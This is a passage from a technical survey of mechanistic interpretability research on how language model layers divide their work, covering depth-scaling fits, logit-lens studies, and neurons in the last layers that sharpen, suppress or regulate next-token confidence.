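The remaining error has a mean squared length of $\sigma^2/L$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the loss due to limited depth is proportional to $1/L$.

For procedural assembly, the errors come from replacing a smooth curve with straight steps. Each of the $L$ steps leaves an error of order $1/L^2$. If these errors are independent, their sum is of order $1/L^{3/2}$, and the loss, which is the square of that sum, is of order $1/L^3$. If they all point the same way, the sum is of order $1/L$ and the loss falls only as $1/L^2$.

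### Angles between successive states

To see which regime fits, Liu and colleagues measured the angles between successive states on about two million tokens of web text. For Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, they compared each token's angles with two reference patterns. The first has right angles at the first and last layers, close to the model's average there, and 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees) at each of the 22 middle layers. In the second, an "early stop" pattern, the state turns by 0.45 radians at each of the six layers after the first and then does not turn again until the last layer.

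About 99.6% of tokens fell in a cluster near the even pattern and 0.4% in a cluster near the early-stop pattern. The tokens checked in the smaller cluster were the first tokens of documents, which have no context to process. Under compositional assembly, many easy tokens should finish early. The measurement is not decisive, though, because layers can keep turning the residual stream even when they no longer help the prediction.

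In Pythia models, doubling the number of layers about halves the average turn per middle layer. The extra layers therefore seem to divide the same overall change into smaller steps rather than add new stages after it. Csordás and colleagues' linear maps between two Qwen models also suggest this.

This fits both procedural assembly and ensemble averaging, so Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between neighbouring updates. It was typically large, which counts against a smooth path. At first sight it also seems to count against averaging, since layers that estimate the same change should agree. But in the averaging model above, the expected cosine similarity between two updates is about

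$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If each error is typically three times as long as the shared part, the cosine between two updates is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. The shared parts still add up while the errors partly cancel, and over 100 layers the remaining error would be about 0.3 times as long as $v$. Nearly perpendicular updates are therefore equally compatible with averaging and with layers that do unrelated things, so angles alone can't distinguish the two.

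### How the loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues then looked at the loss, using results for the Chinchilla models, a large set of language models that DeepMind trained at many different sizes. They fitted

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_w}{w^{\alpha_w}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \mathcal{L}_0$$

where $w$ is the length of the stream vector, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. After they left out the 40 results with the highest loss, 203 remained. The fit gave a depth exponent $\alpha_L$ of 1.2 ± 0.3, and its predictions were off by 0.4% on average. That is close to the value of 1 for averaging and six standard errors below the value of 3 for a smooth path.

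They repeated the fit with $L-2$ in place of $L$, to leave out the first and last layers, and obtained 1.1 ± 0.2. They take this as further support for treating the end layers separately, but the support is weak because the difference between the two fits is well within the error.

The exponent is also less certain than the good fit suggests. The deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, with depth growing roughly as $w^{0.67}$. A depth term with an exponent of 1.2 therefore shrinks about as $w^{-0.8}$, close to the fitted width term, which shrinks as $w^{-0.98}$, so the two terms are hard to separate with this data. Liu and colleagues also refitted the equation to 200 random resamples of the data, and the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Both methods are meant to measure the same uncertainty, so a fifteenfold difference between their estimates suggests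 that at least one is unreliable here.

### The teacher–student experiment

The same exponent can arise in more than one way, so Liu and colleagues built a small model in which they could control the process to be learned. A "teacher" network of 128 layers turned random inputs into probability distributions over 128 outcomes. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce these distributions. The teacher and students all had residual connections and MLPs but no attention.

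In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its states followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had independent random weights, and the states moved more like a random walk. A student with few layers can approximate a smooth path by taking larger steps, but with a random walk it has to approximate the overall change instead.

With independent weights, the loss fell roughly as $1/L$. The students also resembled language models in that their layers turned the stream by similar angles, these angles shrank as $1/L$, and neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular. With shared weights, the exponent on $1/L$ rose toward 3 when training had converged. But when the teacher's distributions were sharply peaked, training was slow and the exponent stayed near 1 even with shared weights.

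This exception weakens the conclusion because an exponent near 1 could come from a smooth process that the model has not finished learning. Liu and colleagues argue that the exponent near 1 with peaked distributions is a sign of incomplete training, and that fully trained models are the relevant comparison. But next-token distributions are often sharply peaked, and developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling slowly. The angles between updates don't rule out a smooth process either, since they were smaller in students of the smooth teacher but still far from zero.

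Liu and colleagues also gave the students a layer design that follows smooth curves more accurately. Each layer has two MLPs, and the first estimates the state halfway through the step. The exponent rose to about 4 with shared teacher weights but stayed near 1 with independent weights. A better test would be to train language models of several depths with this design and see whether a more accurate step helps them too.

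Liu and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same scaling and similar states. Their case for averaging is plausible, but it rests on a resemblance between a toy model and language models rather than a direct test of what each layer contributes.

### Why the averaging result excludes the first and last layers

The averaging result concerns the middle layers. If the first and last layers also shared a task with many others and averaged their errors, the turn at each should shrink as models get deeper. Across Pythia models of different depths it hardly changes, which is some evidence against an ensemble at the start of the stack.

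The last layer's steady turn is consistent with its function staying the same at any depth. Qwen 2.5 models show a similar pattern, but in OPT, an older family from Meta, the last layer does not turn the stream by a large angle on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last few OPT layers carry out a fixed operation together, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the angle at the last layer does not reliably show where that operation begins.

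Their "middle" runs from layer 2 to layer $L-1$, so it includes most of the first half, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers depend on one another. The two studies used different models, apart from members of the Qwen family, which may explain part of the conflict. They also measured different things. Small, even turns show how a model spreads a change over its layers, but each turn could still depend on earlier ones. In the averaging model, each layer's contribution is fixed in advance, so skipping a layer would leave later contributions unchanged. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B does change them, so the skipping test is the better evidence on that part of the stack.

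### Whether harder problems use more layers

If layers build on one another, a problem with more steps should need more layers. A layer can't use a result that a later layer computes, so the second step of a calculation has to come after the first.

In one of several tests for this, Csordás and colleagues replaced the stream at a single token after a given layer with an average stream, so that later layers could no longer read information from that token. If the answer doesn't change, the model has already finished reading from that token. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers in a sum with several operations stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle, although one would expect the numbers in later operations to matter for longer. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but the second half of the layers again had little effect.

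They also calculated a depth score for each problem:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on the updates of all later layers at future tokens. A higher score means the important layers lie deeper. The experiment used 20 competition problems at each difficulty level of MATH and 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty level in MATH or with the number of steps in MQuAKE.

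*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies related measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. According to Curth and colleagues, it found no systematic change in relative depth across sentence completion, school mathematics and competition mathematics.

These tests could miss some forms of composition. Attention might copy all the numbers to the final position by the middle of the stack, and later layers could then combine them there, one step at a time. Replacing the stream at the original numbers would then have no effect, even though the calculation had not finished. The depth score could miss composition for a different reason. It is a weighted average of layer numbers, so it stays the same if a hard problem uses more layers on both sides of that average, and it falls if the extra work starts earlier.

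Training also affects how models use their depth. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and found that later layers seemed to become more important, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. Small models they trained on arithmetic from scratch did use deeper layers for later steps. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same weights at several depths, and in models trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. The researchers examined only four examples by hand, but the experiment suggests that the transformer design alone does not explain why large language models make limited use of their depth.

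### Family relations of increasing length

Curth and colleagues chose a task with a more precise measure of difficulty, the number of links in a chain of family relations. Each story states a chain, and the model has to work out how the people at its two ends are related. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The chains had 2 to 10 links, with 100 stories for each length. The answer was always a single token, so the model could not write out intermediate steps.

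They first used the logit lens to find the layer where the right answer emerged. In most smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

They then changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and copied single states from the original run into the run on the changed story. If copying the state at the changed word restored the original answer, the model had not yet moved all the necessary information from that word to later positions. If copying the state at the final position restored the answer, the necessary information had already reached that position. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer.

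In the main experiment, whose stories contained only brothers and sisters before the change, information also tended to reach the final position earlier in longer stories. This second effect disappeared with a wider range of relations. Most pretrained models took in the last relation last, but otherwise they showed no consistent order. These results are evidence that models adjust their use of depth, but only weak evidence that they compose the links step by step, because doing so should produce a consistent order.

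They may also explain why Csordás and colleagues found no effect of difficulty. If a longer chain makes a model start combining information earlier, the depth score may not rise. Curth and colleagues give other reasons for the difference, including that *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* defines difficulty more loosely and averages over many answer tokens, most of which may need little reasoning.

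The evidence became clearer after fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, or LoRA, a lighter method that here made restricted changes to the attention weights only. After either kind of training, the models used more layers to move information between positions when the chain was longer. In the fully fine-tuned models, the correct answer also emerged in later layers for longer chains, and the order in which relations reached the final position was clearest. However, these models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse than the LoRA models on chains of 11 to 15 links.

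Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model must use some layers for other work, such as joining word pieces, which leaves fewer for a long chain of reasoning. The results fit this explanation. The LoRA models kept an early stretch of layers in which little information about the relations moved between positions, whereas the fully fine-tuned models used all their layers to move it.

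### One intermediate result that a later one needs

Tests of difficulty are an indirect way to detect composition. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for it more directly in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, by removing a specific intermediate result and checking whether the next one still appeared. Their prompts give the months in which a meeting starts and ends, then ask when an equally long period starting in a third month would end. For example, if the meeting runs from January to March and the second period starts in May, the answer is July.

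Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the three months as numbers. The model needs the difference $\gamma = B - A$ and the answer $D = C + \gamma$, counting in a cycle of twelve. The prompt never states $\gamma$. Arora and colleagues ran all 1,728 combinations of months in ten wordings and recorded the stream at the last position after every layer. They then split each state $\phi$ into an overall mean, parts that depend on one month, parts that depend on two and a part that depends on all three. The part for $A$ and $B$, for example, is

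$$h_{AB} = \mathbb{E}_C[\phi] - \mu - h_A - h_B$$

where $\mathbb{E}_C$ averages over the third month, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the effects of each month alone. The three-month part, $h_{ABC}$, is whatever remains after subtracting all the others. The split is exact. Information that depends on $\gamma$ but on neither month alone has to appear in $h_{AB}$, and the corresponding information about $D$ has to appear in $h_{ABC}$.

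In Llama-3.1-8B, $h_{AB}$ reflected $\gamma$ well before the middle of the stack. The three-month part showed little structure until around layer 19 of 32, where it grew sharply and began to reflect $D$. (Arora and colleagues count layers from 0, so they call this layer 18.) Subtracting $h_{AB}$ from the stream reduced accuracy most when done after layers 16 to 18. From layer 19 on, it was subtracting $h_{ABC}$ that reduced accuracy.

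They then subtracted $h_{AB}$ after layer 16, let the model continue normally, and recalculated the split at each later layer. The sharp rise in $h_{ABC}$ at layer 19 no longer occurred. Some of its structure returned in later layers, but $h_{ABC}$ stayed much smaller than usual. The model therefore performs composition in the strict sense, first computing the difference between the first two months and then using it to compute the answer a few layers later.

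Subtracting part of the stream could lower accuracy simply by producing an unfamiliar state. As a control, Arora and colleagues subtracted the parts for the other two pairs of months. This barely changed accuracy, even though these parts were also highly structured. The control is imperfect because those parts were smaller. At layer 16, in one of the ten wordings, $h_{AB}$ had an average length of 2.4 for pairs of months half a year apart, compared with 0.9 and 1.5 for the other two.

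Two other experiments are harder to explain in this way, because their effects were more specific than those of an arbitrary disturbance would be. Replacing the vector for one value of $\gamma$ with the vector for another tended to shift the answer by the corresponding number of months. Replacing $h_{AB}$ with the matching part from prompts about hours of the day restored much of the lost accuracy.

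In seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, $h_{AB}$ mattered at an earlier depth than $h_{ABC}$. The experiment that directly connects the two covers only Llama-3.1-8B and only months. It also doesn't identify the layers that computed $\gamma$, because $h_{AB}$ contains the contributions of all layers up to that point. The task has a single correct answer that follows from simple arithmetic, unlike most next-token predictions.

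The result still helps in judging the tests on whole layers. Csordás and colleagues found that, in models including Llama-3.1-8B, every number in a sum stopped mattering near the middle of the network. With the months, the information is already at the last position by then, and the model computes the answer there over the next few layers. So some composition continues just past the midpoint, where replacing the stream at the original tokens would not detect it. Averaging over the whole second half can also hide a few such layers.

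### Ensembles within larger stages

Composition and averaging can coexist if groups of layers share a task and each group uses the results of the group before it. Liu and colleagues allow for this, and reject only the idea that every additional layer adds its own level of abstraction. A very deep model may have many more layers than separate tasks. Adding layers would then enlarge the groups and reduce the errors within each.

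To illustrate this, Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B a sentence about the Space Needle and measured the probability of "Seattle" as the next word. They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the model fail, and then restored the original state at one layer and position at a time. Restoring states at the words of the name helped in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the state at "downtown" helped in a later one. They suggest that the earlier group retrieves facts about the building and the later group extracts the city. They also report that, in published results for three other models, the corresponding groups span more layers in deeper models.

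The two groups are good evidence that the model processes the name before it produces the city, but weaker evidence for averaging inside each group. The stream after any layer contains everything earlier layers added, so restoring it can recover the answer at many successive depths even if only one layer retrieved the fact. Liu and colleagues rely partly on the uneven recovery from layer to layer, but that evidence comes from one sentence in one model, since the smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise.

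Experiments on attention heads also point to some specialisation in the middle of the stack. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how much information its activity carried jointly with another head's that neither carried alone. High-scoring heads were most common in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the highest-scoring heads first reduced accuracy the most, removing heads in random order reduced it less, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first reduced it the least. The order should matter little if the heads were interchangeable members of one ensemble. But the score uses only the length of each head's output vector, so it can't show what information the heads combine.

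Zhang and colleagues also tested whether middle layers represent patterns independently of the words that form them. They used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a classifier to recognise patterns from a layer's update using one set of words, then tested it on the other set. It worked best when the update came from a middle layer. At about the same depth, the words themselves became harder to identify. A middle layer can therefore add information about relations between tokens, which requires earlier layers or its own attention to have combined information from those tokens. The layers that do this may still duplicate some of one another's work, but as a group they can't come first.

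## How the last layers change the next-token prediction

A model that has computed an answer must still convert it into scores for particular tokens, and much of this conversion happens in the second half of its layers. The conversion is easiest to study in the last layers, because little or nothing separates them from the unembedding. Each neuron in these layers adds to the residual stream along a direction set by fixed weights, but the size of its contribution can change from token to token. Whether the last layers apply nearly the same transformation to every input depends on how much and in what way these contributions vary.

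### When the prediction takes shape

The first logit-lens readings suggested that much of the prediction is formed well before the last layers. *interpreting GPT* applies the lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. By the middle layers, the model's final top token was usually already among the leading candidates, and later layers mostly reordered them. After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" in earlier layers and then changed to a comma (the actual next word is "billion").

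For one prompt in the post, the last layers changed the readout far more than they did for most of the abstract. The prompt explains one meaning of "plasma" and then repeats the phrase that introduced the word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the lens ranked the word low until the last layers. Either these layers retrieved the word, or the residual stream already contained it in a form that the lens can't decode.

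Csordás and colleagues compared the lens's prediction with the final prediction at every layer of Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger and newer model. Near the middle layer, the KL divergence between the two predictions began to drop, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens began to rise sharply. They conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the output distribution.

Lad and colleagues found a similar pattern across their models. They also measured entropy, $-\sum_t p(t)\log p(t)$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 when GPT-2's whole vocabulary shares it equally. Both the entropy of the readout and its divergence from the final prediction stayed high through the early layers and fell steadily from around the midpoint. (One sentence of the paper describes the early divergence as low, but the plotted curves show the opposite.)

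These curves don't show how often the late layers change the top token, because part of the late convergence can be a gain in confidence in the same token. Suppose the lens gives its top token a probability of 0.1 and the final prediction gives that token 0.9, with the other tokens keeping their relative shares. The KL divergence of the final prediction from the lens readout is then about 1.8 nats, although the top token is the same in both.

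*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tracks a model's answers to multiple-choice questions by ranking the four option letters with the logit lens at every layer. It defines the hard decision layer as the one where the option the model finally chose rises most steeply in the ranking. The table gives this layer's position, with accuracy on 100 questions from QASC, a science test that requires combining facts.

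| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy just before it | Accuracy at it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 38% | 56% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 27% | 51% | 67% |

The decision layer was nearly the same on four tests and did not change with the number of options. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that one could remove the layers after it without losing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. That is plausible for Qwen3-4B with lettered options, but Llama-3.1-8B and Granite-3.3-2B each gained 15 or 16 points of accuracy in those layers.

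The later layers' contribution also depends on the format of the question. When the options were labeled with roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 57% at layer 25 and 77% at the final layer. The last eleven layers added 20 points, compared with 2 for the same questions with letters. This is evidence against a clean division between layers that determine the answer and layers that only refine it, although each accuracy, measured on 100 questions, has a standard error of up to 5 points.

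The model may also compute its answer before the jump, which would then mark only where the lens can read that answer. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate affine correction for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the correction, the readout after layer 1 gave the model's final top token at 28–33% of positions. Without it, the lens did so at only about 1% of positions through the early layers.

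They then divided the stack into three phases by how much the corrections' main directions change from one layer to the next. These directions change quickly at first, stay fairly steady through the middle and change quickly again near the end. On average, the phases take up 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth.

In the last phase, the plain logit lens starts to work. Its top token matches the model's final top token at 30–50% of positions, compared with 3–10% in the middle phase. Updates become up to ten times as long, and in seven of the eight models they spread over fewer directions. MLP updates are longer than attention updates in every model. Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as the model writing its predicted token in a form the unembedding can use.

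The update measurements are better evidence for a distinct last phase than the corrections. The method always places one boundary in each half of the stack, so it will find three phases in any model. The correction also shrinks toward zero as the stream approaches its final form. This may make its main directions harder to estimate and may produce some of the change near the end. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions, so their results describe the last phase but don't show what causes the prediction to change.

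### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

An MLP computes a set of numbers from the stream, one per neuron, and each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the stream in proportion to its number, the activation $n_i$. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score:

$$e_i = W_U w_i$$

Lad and colleagues classify neurons by the shape of these effects across the vocabulary. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $e_i$, the two measures are

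$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_t\left(\frac{e_{i,t}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_t\left(\frac{e_{i,t}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens. High kurtosis means that a few tokens receive a much larger push than the rest, and the sign of the skew gives the direction of that push. A neuron that raises the scores of 10 tokens out of 50,000 by the same amount and leaves the others alone has a skew of 71 and a kurtosis of about 5,000. If it lowers those scores instead, the skew is −71 and the kurtosis stays the same. (A normal distribution has values of 0 and 3.) Lad and colleagues call neurons with high kurtosis and positive skew prediction neurons, and those with high kurtosis and negative skew suppression neurons.

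Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint in all 16 models, and their share peaks at roughly 85% of the depth. The steepest fall in KL divergence closely follows their rise. In about the last 10% of layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. The readouts still keep approaching the final prediction there, in some models faster than before. The best-performing Phi models have the most of both types, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons in a layer. These counts are the main evidence for residual sharpening, the last of the four proposed stages.

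The counts include only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so they exclude neurons in early layers that promote a token by influencing later layers. Some of the rise with depth could therefore come from a shift from indirect to direct effects. The counts also classify neurons by their weights, but Llama and Qwen models use gated MLPs, in which activations can be strongly negative. A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect, so a neuron classified as suppressing a token can promote it on some inputs.

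Lad and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations of selected neurons in GPT-2 XL. Given contexts of 24 tokens, the classifiers used activations from the position just before the last token to predict whether that token ended in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The classifiers had an advantage over the model because they had to make only this one distinction, while the model has to choose among all tokens. The gain from combining prediction neurons suggests that they contribute partly independent evidence, as members of an ensemble would.

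### Running late layers twice

If late layers make predictions more confident, running them again should increase that confidence further. Lad and colleagues tested this by repeating each layer in a block of five, so layers 20 to 24 run as 20, 20, 21, 21 and so on. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction, but repeating earlier blocks did not. Scores on some benchmarks also improved when the repeated block started about 80–90% of the way through the model.

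The experiment supports the idea that the second half increases confidence, but it doesn't show that suppression neurons cause the increase. The effect appears throughout the second half, including layers where prediction neurons are more common. Any layer that pushes the stream further toward the current prediction could produce it, and Csordás and colleagues' cosine measurements suggest that many late layers of Llama 3.1 70B strengthen what the stream already contains. The better benchmark scores are also hard to attribute to confidence alone. If a repeated block only scaled up every token's score by the same factor, it would lower the entropy but leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

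### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns vectors of 768 numbers into token scores, but about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. They still affect the prediction because the final normalisation divides the whole stream by a measure of its size.

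Write $s(h)$ for that measure and $w$ for the neuron's output vector. Leaving out the normalisation's fixed weights and the subtraction of the mean, adding $n\,w$ to the stream gives

$$z = \frac{W_U(h+n\,w)}{s(h+n\,w)} \approx \frac{W_U h}{s(h+n\,w)}$$

since $W_U w$ is close to zero. A larger activation increases the denominator and shrinks every score by the same factor. Suppose the neuron adds a vector as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, which makes the stream 1.41 times as long. If one token led the only other plausible one by 4 points, its lead falls to 2.8 and its probability falls from 98% to 94%.

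To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama2-7B, which supports the limited claim that the last layers of different models regulate confidence by the same mechanism.

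The last layer also contains token frequency neurons, which change each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency $f(t)$ in ordinary text. Adding $c\log f(t)$ to the scores changes the probabilities to

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\,f(t)^c$$

A positive $c$ moves the prediction toward common words, and a negative $c$ moves it away from them. Stolfo and colleagues note that models fall back on word frequencies when they are very uncertain, so these neurons also regulate confidence. Unlike entropy neurons, they can change which token is most likely.

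Lower confidence is useful because the training loss is very high when the model is confidently wrong. Reducing the correct token's probability from 0.99 to 0.98 adds 0.01 to the loss, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3. When text repeats, entropy neurons make the model less certain that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it stops. The last layer can therefore flatten predictions as well as sharpen them, even though entropy generally falls across the last layers.

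### A close reading of GPT-2 Small's last MLP

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) divided the 3,072 neurons of the last MLP in GPT-2 Small into groups and measured what each group contributes on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. (This MLP is in layer 12 in this report and layer 11 in Balogh's numbering, which starts at 0.) Balogh could describe the roles of 27 neurons individually. Seven of them, the "consensus" neurons, are active on most tokens, and more of them are active when the next token is easy to predict. The other 20 fall into three groups and are most active together on 11.3% of tokens, which Balogh calls the exception path.

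| Group | Neurons | Apparent role | Share of the exception path's output length | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push toward common words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

The Core neurons produce more than half of the output but barely affect the loss, so the length of an update is a poor guide to its importance. Removing all 20 neurons together raises perplexity by 2.1%, whereas the separate effects add up to 1.2%. Some of the groups may therefore compensate for one another's absence.

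In a prompt about astronauts landing on the moon in 1969, the stream already favours "moon" before the last MLP. Adding the Core's output shifts the prediction toward "the", and then adding the output of the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons shifts it back to "moon". Balogh found this pattern in 10 of 12 prompts. The two steps reflect the order in which Balogh added the outputs, since the neurons all act at once in the model.

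The effect of the whole MLP depends strongly on how many of the seven consensus neurons are active. When none are, the MLP raises the probability of the actual next token by 18.7 percentage points on average. With four active, it raises the probability by only 1.4 points. With five, it lowers the probability by 0.4 points, and with all seven, by 2.0 points. At least five were active on 89% of tokens, so the MLP lowers the probability of the actual next token by about 1 point on average.

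Balogh concludes that the MLP is counterproductive on predictable tokens and that skipping it there could save computation and improve predictions. Average probabilities don't establish this, because training minimises the logarithmic loss, under which a small drop in probability on an easy token can be worth accepting to avoid a large loss on a surprising one. The ranking of tokens also improved where the average probability fell most, which was with all seven consensus neurons active. The MLP made the top prediction correct at 7,674 of those positions and made it wrong at 3,530. A better test would skip the MLP on predictable tokens and measure the loss.

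Balogh also argues that only the last layer has such a readable structure. Part of the evidence is how often neurons fire together, measured as the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This ratio reaches 0.998 among the Core neurons, while an automatic search of the first eleven layers found nothing above 0.38. But the same search found only 0.12 in layer 12, where the Core neurons are, so it could easily have missed a similar group elsewhere. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of text.

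### Late suppression of correct answers

The last layers can also push a model away from a correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, linear classifiers could recover the right count from the residual stream at the word's last token more than 80% of the time.

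To find where the correct count lost out, they applied the logit lens before and after each part of each layer and measured a probability gap:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

Datta and colleagues used about 100 prompts that each model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the MLP of the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, attention widened it by another 9 points and the MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last layer's MLP widened the gap by about 7.5 points and its attention by only 0.2. The researchers call these parts negative components because they appear to override a correct intermediate result.

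The measurements don't establish this, because the gap can grow without any change in the model's preference. Suppose the wrong count has a probability of 0.03 and the right one 0.01, a gap of 0.02. If the model then becomes more confident that the next token is a number, these probabilities might rise to 0.6 and 0.2. The gap would grow to 0.4, but the wrong count would still be three times as likely as the right one. Choosing only prompts that the model answers incorrectly also guarantees that the gap is positive at the end. Comparing the scores of the two counts directly, on both correctly and incorrectly answered prompts, would distinguish suppression from a general rise in confidence.

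The classifiers are limited too, because their accuracy was below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. The researchers' patching experiments offer some further evidence, since copying one Qwen attention head's activation from a run with the correct count made the answer worse. They describe this head as being in the final layer, but its label, L32, would place it three layers before the end of the 36-layer model.

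In Qwen2.5-3B, late components push toward the same answer for almost every word, much as a fixed offset would. But about half of the last layer's effect comes through attention, and a fixed map can reproduce that half only if attention adds much the same content each time.

### Very large activations at the first token

At a few positions, usually the first token of the text, some entries of the residual stream grow to hundreds or thousands of times the size of those at other positions. Researchers call these massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one early layer and shows that they then stay nearly the same through the middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's stream also points in almost the same direction for very different inputs. In an appendix, the paper reports that the model produces massive activations at the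 first token again in the last two layers. It suggests that these layers may have a different role from the middle ones, but gives no mechanism.

This late growth probably has little direct effect on most predictions. No attention follows the last layer, so a large value that it produces at the first position can affect only the prediction made from that position. A large value produced one layer earlier could reach other positions through the last layer's attention.

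The first token can, however, distort measurements of how much the last layers do. If one update in a thousand is a thousand times as long as the others, it roughly doubles the average length. Lombardo and colleagues averaged update lengths over tokens, so the first token could account for some of the late growth they found. Lad and colleagues also report that MLP outputs grow toward the end in all 16 models. A median, or an average without the first token, would show how much of the growth occurs at ordinary positions.

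### Fixed directions and selective firing

The neurons of the last layer form a fixed repertoire. With $b$ as a constant vector, the MLP's output is

$$m_L = b + \sum_i n_i\,w_i$$

The combined update from a group of neurons, like a whole layer's update, is a constant average plus a part that varies with the input. The varying part depends on which neurons are active, and even ten neurons that are each either on or off can produce 1,024 different updates.

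The variation in the neurons' activations matters, because the loss changed when Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation. This counts against an earlier suggestion by Katz and Belinkov that entropy neurons might only add a constant to the residual stream. The "-ing" classifiers also could not have worked if the activations had been the same in every context.

But dependence on the input doesn't by itself refute the fixed-map version of the claim, because a linear map also gives different outputs for different inputs. The test is whether activations change in proportion to the stream. GPT-2's neurons use a function that passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. A neuron that gets large positive inputs for every token therefore acts almost linearly, and a fixed matrix can closely reproduce it, which isn't possible for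 a neuron that switches on only for certain tokens.

The massive activations of the early layers are an extreme case of such switching. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one entry of the input to a particular MLP controls whether they appear. When that entry moves far enough in one direction, the MLP's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of the MLP's weights. The entry's position and these columns are the same for every text, but most tokens never trigger the switch. It is unknown whether the late massive activations have a similar switch.

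In GPT-2 Small's last MLP, the exception neurons also behave more like switches than like a linear map. The distribution of activations for the neuron that marks the exception path has two peaks, one near 0.3 and one above 1.5, and only 11.3% of tokens reach the higher range. The MLP helps most on the rare tokens where few or no consensus neurons are active. A single linear map could therefore match the last layer closely on ordinary tokens and score well on average, but fail where the layer contributes most.

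## Whether one fixed linear map can replace the last layers

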